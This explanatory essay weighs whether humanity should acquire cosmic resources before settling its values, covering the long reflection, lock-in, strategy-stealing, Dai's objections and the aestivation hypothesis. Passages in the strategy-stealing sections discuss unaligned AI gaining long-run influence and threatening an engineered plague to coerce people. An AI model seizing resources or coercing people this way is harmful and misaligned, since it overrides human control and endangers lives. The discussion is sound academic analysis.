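# Expand First, Reflect Later: Whether Acquiring Resources Early Keeps the Choice of Values Open

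## The question and the ideas it rests on

Humanity may one day be able to use the energy of whole stars and the matter of other planetary systems, and eventually of other galaxies. Philosophers who study the long-term future ask what humanity should do if this happens before anyone knows which uses of those resources would be good. It could acquire the resources first and decide later how to use them, or it could work out what is valuable before expanding. Defenders of expanding first argue that resources keep options open, because whoever holds them can use them for whatever purpose they later judge best. Defenders of reflecting first reply that expansion may determine who holds the resources and how they use them, leaving few options open by the time the reflection is done.

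William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the resources available), described a version of each on the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment podcast in 2018. In one, humanity thinks for perhaps a million years before it acts. In the other, it divides the universe among the ten billion or so people alive, giving each a thousand galaxies by his rough figures, and lets them trade afterwards. He thought the division would turn out fairly well, but he worried that, if moral questions have correct answers, many of the owners might never find them.

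### Four steps of expansion

Expansion means gaining resources on a large scale, above all beyond Earth. It consists of four steps, which need not happen together:

- Reaching is getting something to the resources. A spacecraft that crosses to another star and slows down there has reached it.
- Claiming is gaining control that others respect or cannot overturn. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the first group to arrive at a star system would own it.
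- Developing is building the means to use the resources. Robots aboard the craft might put up factories and a radio telescope, then wait for instructions from home.
- Committing is putting resources to a use, or under a holder, that nobody can later change at acceptable cost. A probe that releases microbes on a distant planet has committed it, because no one can call the microbes back.

The second and third examples come from *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay MacAskill wrote for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small craft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. If so, reaching other star systems takes relatively little energy and could happen long before anyone has decided what to do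 on arrival. The microbe example comes from Caleb, a philosopher who has written a book against unrestrained space settlement. He regards it as effectively irreversible, along with independent colonies able to expand further.

The dispute is about whether a civilisation can have the first three steps without the fourth. The waiting robots suggest that it can. They have arrived, taken possession and built an industry, and its output could still go to almost anything. An independent colony may use much the same machinery, but it has settlers with their own aims and the means to send out more ships. Claiming stars may also be enough to commit a civilisation. MacAskill argues that star systems might have defence dominance, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to take. The first owners could then keep their stars indefinitely, even if the use of each star remained open. Trade and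 gifts might move some stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one, and an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

### Moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right, rather than about the facts. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), MacAskill uses the example of a glass of beer to explain how to act under it. The beer is 99 per cent likely to be delicious and 1 per cent likely to be poisoned. If the pleasure counts as 1 and death as −100, the expected value of drinking is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so the drinker should leave it even on numbers that greatly understate how bad death is. MacAskill wants people to treat moral views the same way. They give each view *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, judge how good or bad an act *a* would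 be if that view were true, *v*ᵢ(*a*), and choose the act with the highest sum of *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*a*).

The sum needs a common scale, which moral theories do not provide. MacAskill gives the example of choosing whether to kill one person to save five. Refusing is wrong under a theory that counts only consequences, killing is wrong under a theory of strict duties, and it is hard to say under which theory more is at stake. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether to expand before reflecting. On some views an unused galaxy is a vast loss, on others a badly used one is far worse than an empty one, and nobody can weigh these risks against each other without a common scale.

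The case for taking the uncertainty seriously is mostly historical. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still believed slavery was justified, and MacAskill infers that people today probably hold equally bad beliefs without noticing. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, who helped found effective altruism with MacAskill, sees a clear decline in persecution over the centuries but points to remaining injustices, including the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry (*The Long Reflection*, an extract from his book *The Precipice*, 2020).

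Errors of this kind could matter more in space than on Earth. Some utilitarians want to bring about the best experiences, and others want to satisfy preferences as fully as possible. Today the two groups would recommend nearly the same actions, because getting what one wants usually makes life feel better too. MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that, with few technological limits, the best arrangement of things might look quite different under each view. A mistake too small to notice now could then lose most of the value a galaxy might have had.

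### Option value

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that keeps later choices open when the chooser may learn something relevant before making them. For example, a student who has applied to a university abroad and may move next year rents by the month, although a two-year lease is cheaper. Paying the extra rent lets the student wait for the university's reply before deciding.

The option to choose later is valuable only if reflection would improve the choice. Suppose a civilisation sees two possible uses for a galaxy, thinks each equally likely to be the right one, and values the right use at 100 and the wrong use at 0. Choosing now yields 50 on average. If reflection would identify the right use nine times in ten, choosing afterwards yields 90 on average, so the option is worth 40, minus any value lost by waiting.

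The value of keeping the choice open also depends on who will be choosing. Lukas Gloor, whose essay on moral views that give priority to preventing suffering is quoted at length in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), criticises the common argument that humanity should just make sure it survives, because its descendants will know better and can always decline to settle space. Gloor replies that this option has value mainly in futures where careful and open-minded people are in charge, and those futures have already avoided most of the bad outcomes. The danger is greater in futures where such people lose control. In the calculation above, if there is only an even chance that the galaxy's holders would act on what reflection found, and they otherwise choose blindly, the average falls from 90 to 70 and the option's worth from 40 to 20. Gloor still gives option value some weight, but much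 less than its enthusiasts do.

Both sides of the dispute appeal to option value, but they have different options in mind. Those who would expand first want to keep open the choice of how to use resources, which requires having resources. Those who would reflect first want to keep open the choice of whether to expand at all, and on whose behalf, which a civilisation can lose by expanding.

### Instrumental goals

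An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve something else, as most people want money. Some instrumental goals serve nearly every final aim, and the obvious candidates are energy, materials and power. Theorems about power-seeking make this idea precise for artificial agents. If a civilisation will want resources whatever it ends up valuing, it seems to have no reason to delay gathering them until it has settled its values.

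MacAskill draws a worry from much the same premise. He writes in the Forethought essay that keeping power helps people whatever they value. But other people want power too, so those who have it must defend it, and leaving the future open can begin to look reckless. Neither a liberal nor a fascist government would gladly risk being succeeded by the other. If resources suit every goal, every party has a reason to seize them and keep them from the others. Their usefulness therefore makes early acquisition attractive, but it also gives whoever acquires them a motive to settle the choice of values before reflection is over.

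### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for reflecting first is the long reflection, a period in which humanity avoids irreversible steps and works out what is valuable before acting on a cosmic scale. As MacAskill described it to Wiblin and Harris in January 2018, humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing and gain far greater intelligence, technology and knowledge of the world. It would then spend tens of thousands of years without moving to the stars or building civilisation to any one plan, while perhaps ten billion people debated what matters. He compared this to a person thinking before choosing a career, and said that tens of thousands of years in a future of billions are the equivalent of a few minutes.

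Ord makes the long reflection the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its potential is low and stays low. It then reflects, and finally puts its conclusions into practice. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), Ord says people should spend quite a while working out what to do with the universe before they act, because they may be unable to revise what they do. He thinks the result should be something that people would still agree with in a thousand years, not a truce based on the balance of power when the fighting stopped. If some disagreements can't be resolved, he would accept the best compromise available. MacAskill doubts that the process would end in certainty, and suggests that humanity might divide its resources among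 moral views in proportion to how probable each then seems.

MacAskill also thinks it would be reckless to tell very capable AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, because that would close the options the period is meant to protect. He would have the systems supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience to learn from, but leave the judgement to people, at least at first.

Proposed lengths for the long reflection differ by a factor of several thousand. The entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists most of them. Ord wrote of centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested thousands or millions. By September 2018 MacAskill was speaking of perhaps a million years, which is between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of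 the half-billion to a billion years that he thinks remain for life on Earth. Ord has also said that the period could last as long as it needs to.

A longer reflection requires greater security beforehand. *What is existential security*, a forum post built around passages from Ord's book, points out that even a very low yearly risk, if it never falls, makes a catastrophe almost certain given enough time. At one chance in a million per year, the risk of catastrophe is about 1 per cent over a reflection of ten thousand years and about 63 per cent over a million years.

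These accounts also differ in how much expansion they rule out. In MacAskill's January 2018 version, nobody moves to the stars, which rules out even reaching them. The Global Priorities Institute gave the attempt to spread to the stars as its example of an irreversible decision that might warrant a long reflection. Ord speaks of pausing before humanity goes and does something with the universe, which, read literally, would allow a probe to land near a distant star and leave the star untouched. None of the three distinguishes between reaching a star and committing it to a use.

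### Lock-in

The long reflection is meant to prevent lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman defined the term in *AGI and Lock-in*, a study of whether artificial general intelligence (AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people can) could make institutions last indefinitely. On their definition, which MacAskill quotes in the Forethought essay, a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time and much less afterwards, when far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability. They define global value lock-in similarly, as a change after which only a much narrower range of values could realistically come to guide the powerful than before.

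MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the word awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course at any time and never will. Defining it as a state that persists does not help much, because a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust in which no single condition lasts. Or one country might dominate the world and then change its system of government many times, and its victory could still have changed how valuable the far future is likely to be. There is also no sharp line between a "significant" reduction in uncertainty and a lesser one.

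He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". It refers to effects that could easily not have happened if history had gone differently, that can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifetime, and that predictably raise or lower how good we should expect that future to be. The new term doesn't suggest a locked door, and it allows for degrees.

Lock-in is different from committing, though one act can do both. A probe that seeds one planet with microbes commits that planet but leaves the rest of the future about as open as before. A rule that assigned every reachable star to a permanent owner could both commit the stars and lock in the distribution of power. Lock-in can also happen without anyone leaving Earth, so a civilisation that stayed home to reflect would still be exposed to it. MacAskill, for example, describes a world government that sets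 AI systems to enforce its constitution for ever and stores copies of the original system to check that later ones have not drifted.

### Where the dispute came from

The argument began in 2003, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many possible lives humanity forfeits by delaying the settlement of the stars. Between 2018 and 2020 MacAskill and Ord argued for waiting anyway, first in interviews and then in Ord's book, and the Global Priorities Institute put the long reflection on its research agenda. The main question then was how long humanity could reasonably spend thinking. In 2025 Forethought's work drew attention to what might happen in the meantime. MacAskill listed space settlement among the events that could fix the long-run future within the lifetime of people alive today, and the companion essay *How to make the future better* raised the possibility of postponing settlement.

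## The case for expanding first

As a policy, the case for expanding first consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Resources serve almost any values, so a civilisation can want them before it knows what it values.
2. Whoever acquires resources can hold them unused until those values are clear.
3. Some resources vanish, or go to somebody else, if nobody acquires them early.
4. A civilisation should therefore acquire resources now and decide later how to use them.

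No prominent author seems to defend all of this as advice to humanity, so the full argument has to draw on several writers with different concerns. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on why we see no signs of aliens, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. A civilisation that values happiness could create more happy minds, and one that values knowledge could run and store more research. They make an exception for things that have value only when a whole civilisation can share them, because galaxies that will drift out of contact add little to these.

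The idea that owners can decide later comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. The idea that delay causes losses goes back to Bostrom's 2003 estimate. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković adds that other species may take whatever humanity leaves.

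Sandberg and colleagues come closest to combining these ideas. They describe a civilisation that expands early, stores what it gains and uses it much later. But they are guessing how aliens would behave, and those aliens are waiting for a colder universe, not for moral insight. Christiano thinks settling space sooner matters little, because our decisions shift the date by decades, while the stars change over far longer periods. He wants people to acquire influence early because they may have rivals on Earth.

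### Competing now and deciding later

In game theory, strategy-stealing is a proof that the second player in certain games cannot have a guaranteed win. Suppose the second player at noughts and crosses had a winning strategy. The first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy. An extra mark never does any harm in this game, so the first player would be sure to win as well. The players cannot both win, so the strategy does not exist.

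Christiano applies a looser version to a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with people's own, controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control 99 per cent. He asks whether humans could expect to decide how 99 per cent of the universe is eventually used. His argument relies on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which covers games where all players have the same options and their winnings always add up to one. The humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group copies the AI's strategy. By symmetry, all hundred parties expect to win 1 per cent, so the humans together expect 99 per cent.

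Taylor's theorem applies to a coalition that knows how the others will play and has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1. In Christiano's example *k* is 100. A coalition with less than half of the players has no general guarantee. Taylor shows this with a game in which players choose among *k* actions and the payoff goes to those who chose the most popular one. A majority that acts together always wins, and the players outside it can together expect at most 1/*k* of the winnings. So people who want to keep their values open can use the theorem only if they already hold most of the resources.

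The strategy-stealing assumption extends this result to the real world. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is Christiano's term for power over the future that its holders can decide how to use later. The flexibility matters because humans, unlike an AI that wants paperclips, don't yet know what they want in the long run. But much of what the AI would do in the meantime, such as earning money, would suit almost any goal, so an AI aligned with humans could do the same.

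If the assumption holds, people who don't yet know their values can compete for resources as well as those who do. They could leave the competition to AI systems, take their time deciding what matters, and still have the resources when they finished. If the assumption fails, people who put off the decision will lose ground to rivals who have already decided.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The one he takes most seriously is that people may learn to build powerful AI without learning to align it, in which case only those who share the AI's goals could use it to gain influence. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to act on, and adds that a large majority can often just stop a minority instead of copying it. The 23 readers who estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation were less convinced, with a median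 answer of 28 per cent.

### Dai's objections and Christiano's replies

Wei Dai raised most of the objections in the comments on Christiano's post. One was that an unaligned AI might follow a plan too subtle for humans to observe or understand, so they could not copy it. Christiano replied that humans would not need to, because an aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its plan. Dai then asked how it could do so, since the unaligned AI plans towards a definite final goal and the aligned one has none. Christiano answered that the aligned AI would look for plans that are useful for many different long-term goals, and should do at least that well even if it understood nothing about its user.

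Dai also saw a conflict between keeping up with rivals and keeping people in charge. A corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it and stay in control, is guided by its users, who may not realise that some resource is valuable. Resources here include strategic positions, reputations and technologies that take years to develop. Christiano replied that the AI would act on what its users would want if they had thought about it. If they expected their rivals' resources to be more useful, they would want the AI to gather the same ones.

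Dai answered with an example from chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program can see that it keeps getting better positions, but knowing this doesn't help. The only remedy is to hand every move to another program that plays to win. Christiano had already said he lacked the time to continue, and the thread has no reply to the example. It raises a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to decide later, because people might be able to keep pace with their rivals only by giving up the decisions they had meant to make themselves.

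They also disagreed about how much people care about the distant future. Christiano noted that if an AI devotes all its resources to long-run influence and humans devote a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. He regarded this as a one-off loss, which a majority might partly recover by taxing savers. Dai found that too glib, because people who had reflected might wish they had cared more about the long term, and by then much of the universe's value could have gone to somebody else. Christiano acknowledged that he worries about people neglecting the long-term future, or handing their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

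Dai objected that an unaligned AI might get things only it needs by using up things that humans will turn out to need. An aligned AI that copied this would leave its users with the wrong resources once they had worked out their values. Dai withdrew the objection because Christiano had described his approach as an interim one, which people would replace before they had access to most of the universe's resources, perhaps within a thousand years. The objection matters more for a civilisation that expands first, which can't give that answer because it would be acquiring most of those resources during the interim.

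Finally, Dai suggested that postponing some decisions may be harmful. In certain kinds of bargaining, a party can lose by thinking for too long before it commits itself, because what it learns weakens its position. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that only thinking about the bargain itself would cause this harm, so a civilisation could spend as long as it liked on unrelated problems, such as designing better cooling systems for its computers.

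### The button game

Dai later devised a small game to show how strategy-stealing can fail even between players who care only about outcomes. At most one of the two players, A and B, can win.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Player A moves first and has three choices. A can press a button that ends the game, with a 60 per cent chance that A wins and a 40 per cent chance that both players lose. A can also surrender, which gives player B the win, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three choices, except that pressing the button now gives B the 60 per cent chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

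We can solve the game by starting from B's turn. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this. If A passes, B presses and wins 60 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. If A presses, the result is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A. If A surrenders, B wins for certain, which is worth 2 to A. A therefore surrenders, even though A could have pressed the same button first.

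The assumption that the payoffs always add up to the same total is false. They add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. In a game with a fixed total, one player's loss is the other's gain, so neither can threaten to ruin things for both. When ruin is possible, the player who minds it more is at a disadvantage. A has more to lose because A sees some good in a victory for B. If A valued that victory at less than 1.8, A would do better to press the button. The disadvantage doesn't come from a failure to negotiate, since nobody presses the button in the solution and no other outcome would be better for both players.

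A civilisation that has not settled its values is likely to resemble A. It must accept that its rivals may be partly right, and it wants to preserve a future it doesn't yet know how to use. A rival that is certain of its goal, and sees nothing of value in any other outcome, can take risks that an undecided civilisation would refuse.

Some of the assumption's defenders reply that the total at stake in the real contest is nearly fixed, at least once people have solved alignment and for those who care mainly about long-run resources. Dai doubts this, partly because a race for space could burn up the resources at stake. In another of his models, two players each own half of one galaxy and burn some of it to compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to how much each has burned. Each player does best by burning a quarter of a galaxy when the other does the same. They split the second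 galaxy evenly and finish with three quarters of a galaxy each, whereas a peaceful division would have given each a whole one. The defenders expect a much smaller loss, because fast probes take few resources and using more soon stops making them meaningfully faster.

### Finnveden's list

In another comment on Christiano's post, Finnveden sorted most of the eleven failures into three groups:

- Some goals make influence easier to gather. Developers may find it easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and groups may find it easier to coordinate around simple goals. Some values also depend on living humans to work out what the resources are for, and others don't.
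- The contest has no fixed total. A group can threaten destruction, or try to reduce what others have. A small group can also leave a larger one to pay for things that benefit both, such as a lower risk of extinction.
- People want more than long-run influence. They want to stay alive and to keep in touch with the rest of the world without going insane, and they have many other preferences besides.

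Several of these problems are worse for a side that has not decided what it wants. An AI that wants paperclips doesn't need anyone to keep deliberating, but undecided humans have to keep the people who are deliberating alive and protect them from manipulation, because whoever changes what those people want also changes what their AI will do. Christiano points out that an unaligned AI could exploit the need to keep people alive by threatening to release an engineered plague. He thinks that in an extreme case people could protect themselves by going into storage until they could be revived, or by cutting off nearly all contact with others, but he doubts that many would accept either.

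### The danger of delay

None of this shows that a civilisation with no rivals should hurry into space. Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* argues for settlement on other grounds. It replies to the philosopher Phil Torres, who argued in 2018 that settlers would evolve into many species and live at war or in constant fear of one another. Ćirković thinks there is a real danger that people will take such arguments too seriously, and so delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

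Part of MacAskill's case is that Earth is a single system, which is more fragile than many would be. He cites a traditional estimate of one in a hundred million per year for an asteroid impact that causes extinction, and says that the largest volcanic eruptions are about twice as likely. He infers that without space technology humanity could survive for only a minuscule part of Earth's remaining habitable time. But on his figures the average wait for such an impact is a hundred million years, a tenth to a fifth of the time he thinks remains for life on Earth. The risk of one during a reflection of ten thousand years would be about 0.01 per cent. That is a reason to settle space eventually, but hardly a reason not to reflect for that long first. Settlements within the solar system would also provide much of the protection while leaving other stars alone.

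Ćirković expects interstellar war to be rare because defenders would have an enormous advantage in supplies, information and the ability to concentrate their forces. They could also destroy whatever the attackers had come for, and attackers could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. If he is right, a civilisation could leave distant resources it had acquired unused without much fear of losing them. But if defenders had the advantage, which MacAskill also thinks possible, settlers who had no intention of reflecting would be equally safe.

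Ćirković's last argument, about freedom, responds to Torres's fear of diversity among settlers. He replies that future technology will produce a great variety of minds and bodies on Earth too. Anyone who wants to prevent that variety in space would also have to suppress it on Earth, by force if necessary, which he finds repugnant. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban on settlement meant to keep humanity uniform. A long reflection, however, would require people to delay settling space for a time, and could leave them free to differ in every other way.

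### Reflection in transit

A commenter on the EA Forum has suggested that space settlers could avoid choosing between expanding and reflecting by holding the long reflection during the journey. If nothing travels faster than light, the journey may take thousands or even billions of years. The settlers would have little else to do and could organise their society as they liked. If they decided that settling space was wrong, they could turn back or, at worst, destroy themselves.

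Reflecting during the journey is attractive because it would delay nothing, but passengers on fast ships would have less time to think. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a journey of 1,000 light years takes about 1,010 years by clocks on Earth and about 142 years on board. Reflecting for tens of thousands of years would require slow ships or very distant destinations.

Turning back also takes far more fuel than stopping at the destination. To stop, a ship has to cancel its speed once. To come home, it must stop, build up the same speed in the other direction, and then stop again. The fuel a rocket needs grows exponentially with its total change in speed, so if a ship must be 10 times as heavy with fuel as without to stop once, it must be 1,000 times as heavy to return. Ships that brake against gas or magnetic fields at their destination could save fuel, but they might be unable to stop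 anywhere else.

Even with unlimited fuel, the plan depends on every crew reaching a sound conclusion and acting on it. Radio messages between ships heading in different directions would soon take years to arrive, so the crews would have to reflect separately. If 99 crews turned back and one carried on, that crew could still settle its destination and send out more ships. The crews would also be people who had been willing to leave before the question was answered, and who would have to give up the purpose of their voyage, or their lives, if the answer was no.

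### Storing energy for a colder universe

Aestivation is the summer equivalent of hibernation. Sandberg and colleagues' aestivation hypothesis is that advanced aliens have already spread through space and are now mostly dormant, because their resources will be far more useful when the universe is colder. This requires that the aliens matured long before humanity, coordinated very well, kept control of their territory, and stayed nearly invisible from outside while dormant.

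Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasures by using reversible operations, but they still have to erase bits when they correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin and will cool to a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. A unit of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth, converted to energy and used at that temperature, would power more computation than the entire observable universe would if it were converted and used now.

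Most of the resources would remain while their owners waited. A star loses less than 0.1 per cent of its mass by shining over its whole life, so a civilisation able to turn mass into energy would lose little by leaving stars alone. This would considerably strengthen the case for expanding first, because owners would have a selfish reason to leave their resources unspent. The wait would last more than a trillion years, far longer than a million-year reflection.

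But Sandberg and colleagues also see a problem with deciding everything later. A civilisation may have to plan its settlement early in its history and be unable to renegotiate the plan once the ships have left. It might doubt its values even if it has good reasons for them, so they suggest that the plan make room for other theories of value. A civilisation that did this would be hedging among moral views before departure, and so would already have made part of the choice it meant to postpone.

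Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) raise a stronger challenge to the physics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer. They argue that the hypothesis tacitly assumes this entropy has to go into the background radiation, which is why the temperature of that radiation seems to matter. But the universe is full of things that have not reached their maximum entropy, and they can absorb it too.

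An engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cooler body until the temperatures are equal. It can erase (*S*ₘₐₓ − *S*)/ln 2 bits, where *S* is the entropy of the two bodies at the start and *S*ₘₐₓ is the most they can hold with the same energy. This number does not depend on the temperature of outer space, so a civilisation can erase the same number of bits whether it runs the engine today or a trillion years from now.

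Waiting for the universe to cool would benefit a civilisation only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference of this kind. Until then, even if its own stores had all reached the same temperature, it could enclose some of the colder background radiation in a container, run an engine between the stores and the container, and put the entropy into the enclosed radiation. It could repeat this for as long as there was more matter within reach. Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that cooling is an additional incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including matter that is otherwise inert and useless.

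Their rebuttal therefore strengthens the case for acquiring resources and removes a reason to leave them unspent. Owners who could keep their resources from running down would neither lose nor gain by waiting while others reflected, so whether they waited would depend on how much they cared about the result.

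## The case for reflecting first and limiting expansion meanwhile

Those who would reflect first accept that resources are useful for almost any purpose. But they argue that people are often confidently wrong about which purposes are good, that a small mistake about value could waste most of the universe's potential value, and that distant settlements would be hard to call back. They conclude that moral inquiry should come before settlement.

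### Past and present moral error

In *For A Deep Reflection*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines earlier societies settling space. Settlers a few hundred years ago might have spread slavery across the galaxy, those sixty years ago might have spread segregation, and those leaving today might spread factory farming. Like MacAskill in his example of Aristotle, Bentham's Bulldog infers that people today are probably making serious errors too.

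People who disagree about what is wrong with the world can still accept this argument. In *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that the present looks like a moral catastrophe from many different standpoints. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans object that millions of children die of easily preventable diseases, and socialists object to extreme inequality. These views can't all be right, but if any of them is, most people now tolerate something terrible.

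History also gives some support to expanding first. European settlers took slavery across an ocean, but governments abolished it there centuries later. The analogy therefore supports reflecting first only if mistakes would be harder to correct in space. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how that could happen. If people launched many small self-copying probes, the probes might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, and reversing the decision afterwards could be difficult.

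Past mistakes are a reason to reflect only if reflection helps. Bentham's Bulldog argues that anyone who doubts that it helps should want people to reflect less than they do now, since the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. A sceptic could reply that reflection has diminishing returns, so that a thousand years of it might be hardly better than one year, even if a year is far better than a day. The argument for reflection does not require objective moral truths, just as people who think beauty is subjective can still make a more beautiful garden by planning it carefully.

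One reader of the essay objected that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, a hundred-step argument is sound only about 37 per cent of the time. The reader would therefore reflect and expand in parallel. The objection is a good reason not to rely on reasoning alone, but people can try out new ways of living on Earth, where they can also abandon them. It would justify settling other stars early only if some of the evidence were available nowhere else.

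Reflecting first may require a much shorter pause than Ord and MacAskill first proposed, and Bentham's Bulldog does not ask for a thousand years. Once AI can do most intellectual work, a few years of reflection with its help might achieve more than people could in a millennium.

### How a small mistake could lose most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future that most people would call ideal, in which a hundred billion people are happy and free, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They argue that it might still achieve only a small part of what was possible. It might be too small, because a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much as one solar system. Or its people might own conscious digital minds and treat them like any other software.

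It might also count lives in the wrong way. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare. On a critical-level view, a life adds value if its welfare is above a certain level and subtracts value if it is below. Suppose the level is 10 and settlers fill a galaxy with a trillion people whose welfare is 5 each. The galaxy is worth 5 trillion on the total view and minus 5 trillion on the critical-level view. Settlers who maximised total welfare could therefore produce a disaster on the critical-level view.

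Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to show how one error can cancel many successes. They treat the value of the future as a product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

Each factor averages one half, so the expected value of *V* is (1/2)ᴺ. With five factors this is about 0.03, while the best future in a thousand scores about 0.48. A single bad score is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent future. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If reflection could raise the average of each of five factors from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected value would rise about nineteenfold, from 0.03 to 0.59.

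The gain is this large only because the factors are multiplied. If value were their average, the same improvement would less than double it. The factors may also rise and fall together. *How to make the future better* considers the extreme case in which all five always have the same score, and the expected value is 1/6 instead of 1/32. MacAskill notes that this result favours letting one decision-maker make all the important choices, contrary to most of his own advice. He would treat that argument with great care, because centralised power has a terrible record.

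Readers can test the premise by considering a gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future as having less than half the value of the best achievable one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting the lesser future for certain. They admit it isn't obvious that a wonderful but imperfect future is worth less than half as much as the best one. Anyone who thinks such a future is better than the gamble has less to fear from subtle mistakes and less reason to delay settlement to avoid them.

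Leaving space empty for ever would not avoid the danger. Some environmentalists might want most of the cosmos to remain a nature reserve, but people who want as many flourishing lives as possible would see that as losing nearly everything. MacAskill therefore aims for what he calls viatopia, a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes without yet knowing what they are. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. He sees the long reflection as one proposal for such a state.

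### Preventing vast suffering

Some people would hold back from the stars even if they were sure of their values. Caleb wrote *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. The book examines s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Settlers might spread factory farming or start evolution on distant planets, and with it the suffering of wild animals. They might also entrench tyrannies or create digital minds that suffer in enormous numbers. Caleb argues that people ought not to take an action now if it meets four conditions:

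- It is effectively irreversible.
- The probability that it leads to catastrophe is reliably above zero, even if nobody can estimate how bad the catastrophe would be.
- Nobody can reliably prevent the catastrophe under present conditions.
- Postponing the action would not sacrifice comparable benefits.

Caleb thinks that seeding planets with microbes, founding independent colonies and creating vast populations meet all four conditions. The second condition excludes very little, since almost any large undertaking has some chance of ending in catastrophe. Most defenders of expanding first would deny that the last condition is met, because they think resources will disappear or go to somebody else during a delay. Caleb's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much humanity would lose by waiting.

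Under this argument, the wait would also end at a different point. People who are trying to work out what is valuable can stop waiting once they have an answer they trust. Caleb would have them wait until they could reliably prevent the suffering, and better moral philosophy alone would not make them able to do that. The wait could become permanent if nobody ever found a reliable method.

MacAskill shares the concern but gives it less weight. He estimates that suffering should count perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness, and he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create something terrible. He suspects that improving good futures is usually the higher priority, though he is far from certain.

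Caleb would restrict settlement beyond the solar system but not within it, because he thinks people may be able to govern nearby settlements more reliably. His position would therefore still allow much of the protection that Ćirković hopes settlement would bring.

### Whether survival requires haste

Schwartz (2020), in *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, accepts that humanity has a duty in principle to settle space to survive in the long term, but denies that the duty is urgent. He argues that settlements will not effectively protect humanity for the foreseeable future, so people should prioritize the scientific exploration of space. A base on Mars would at first need a continual supply of parts, fuel and people from Earth, as 80,000 Hours notes, and would be of little use after a catastrophe until it could support itself.

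Schwartz also worries that settlements might wrongfully exploit the settlers and their descendants, who would have had no say in where they were born. He considers settlement impermissible if it would reduce people's freedom to make their own decisions about having children.

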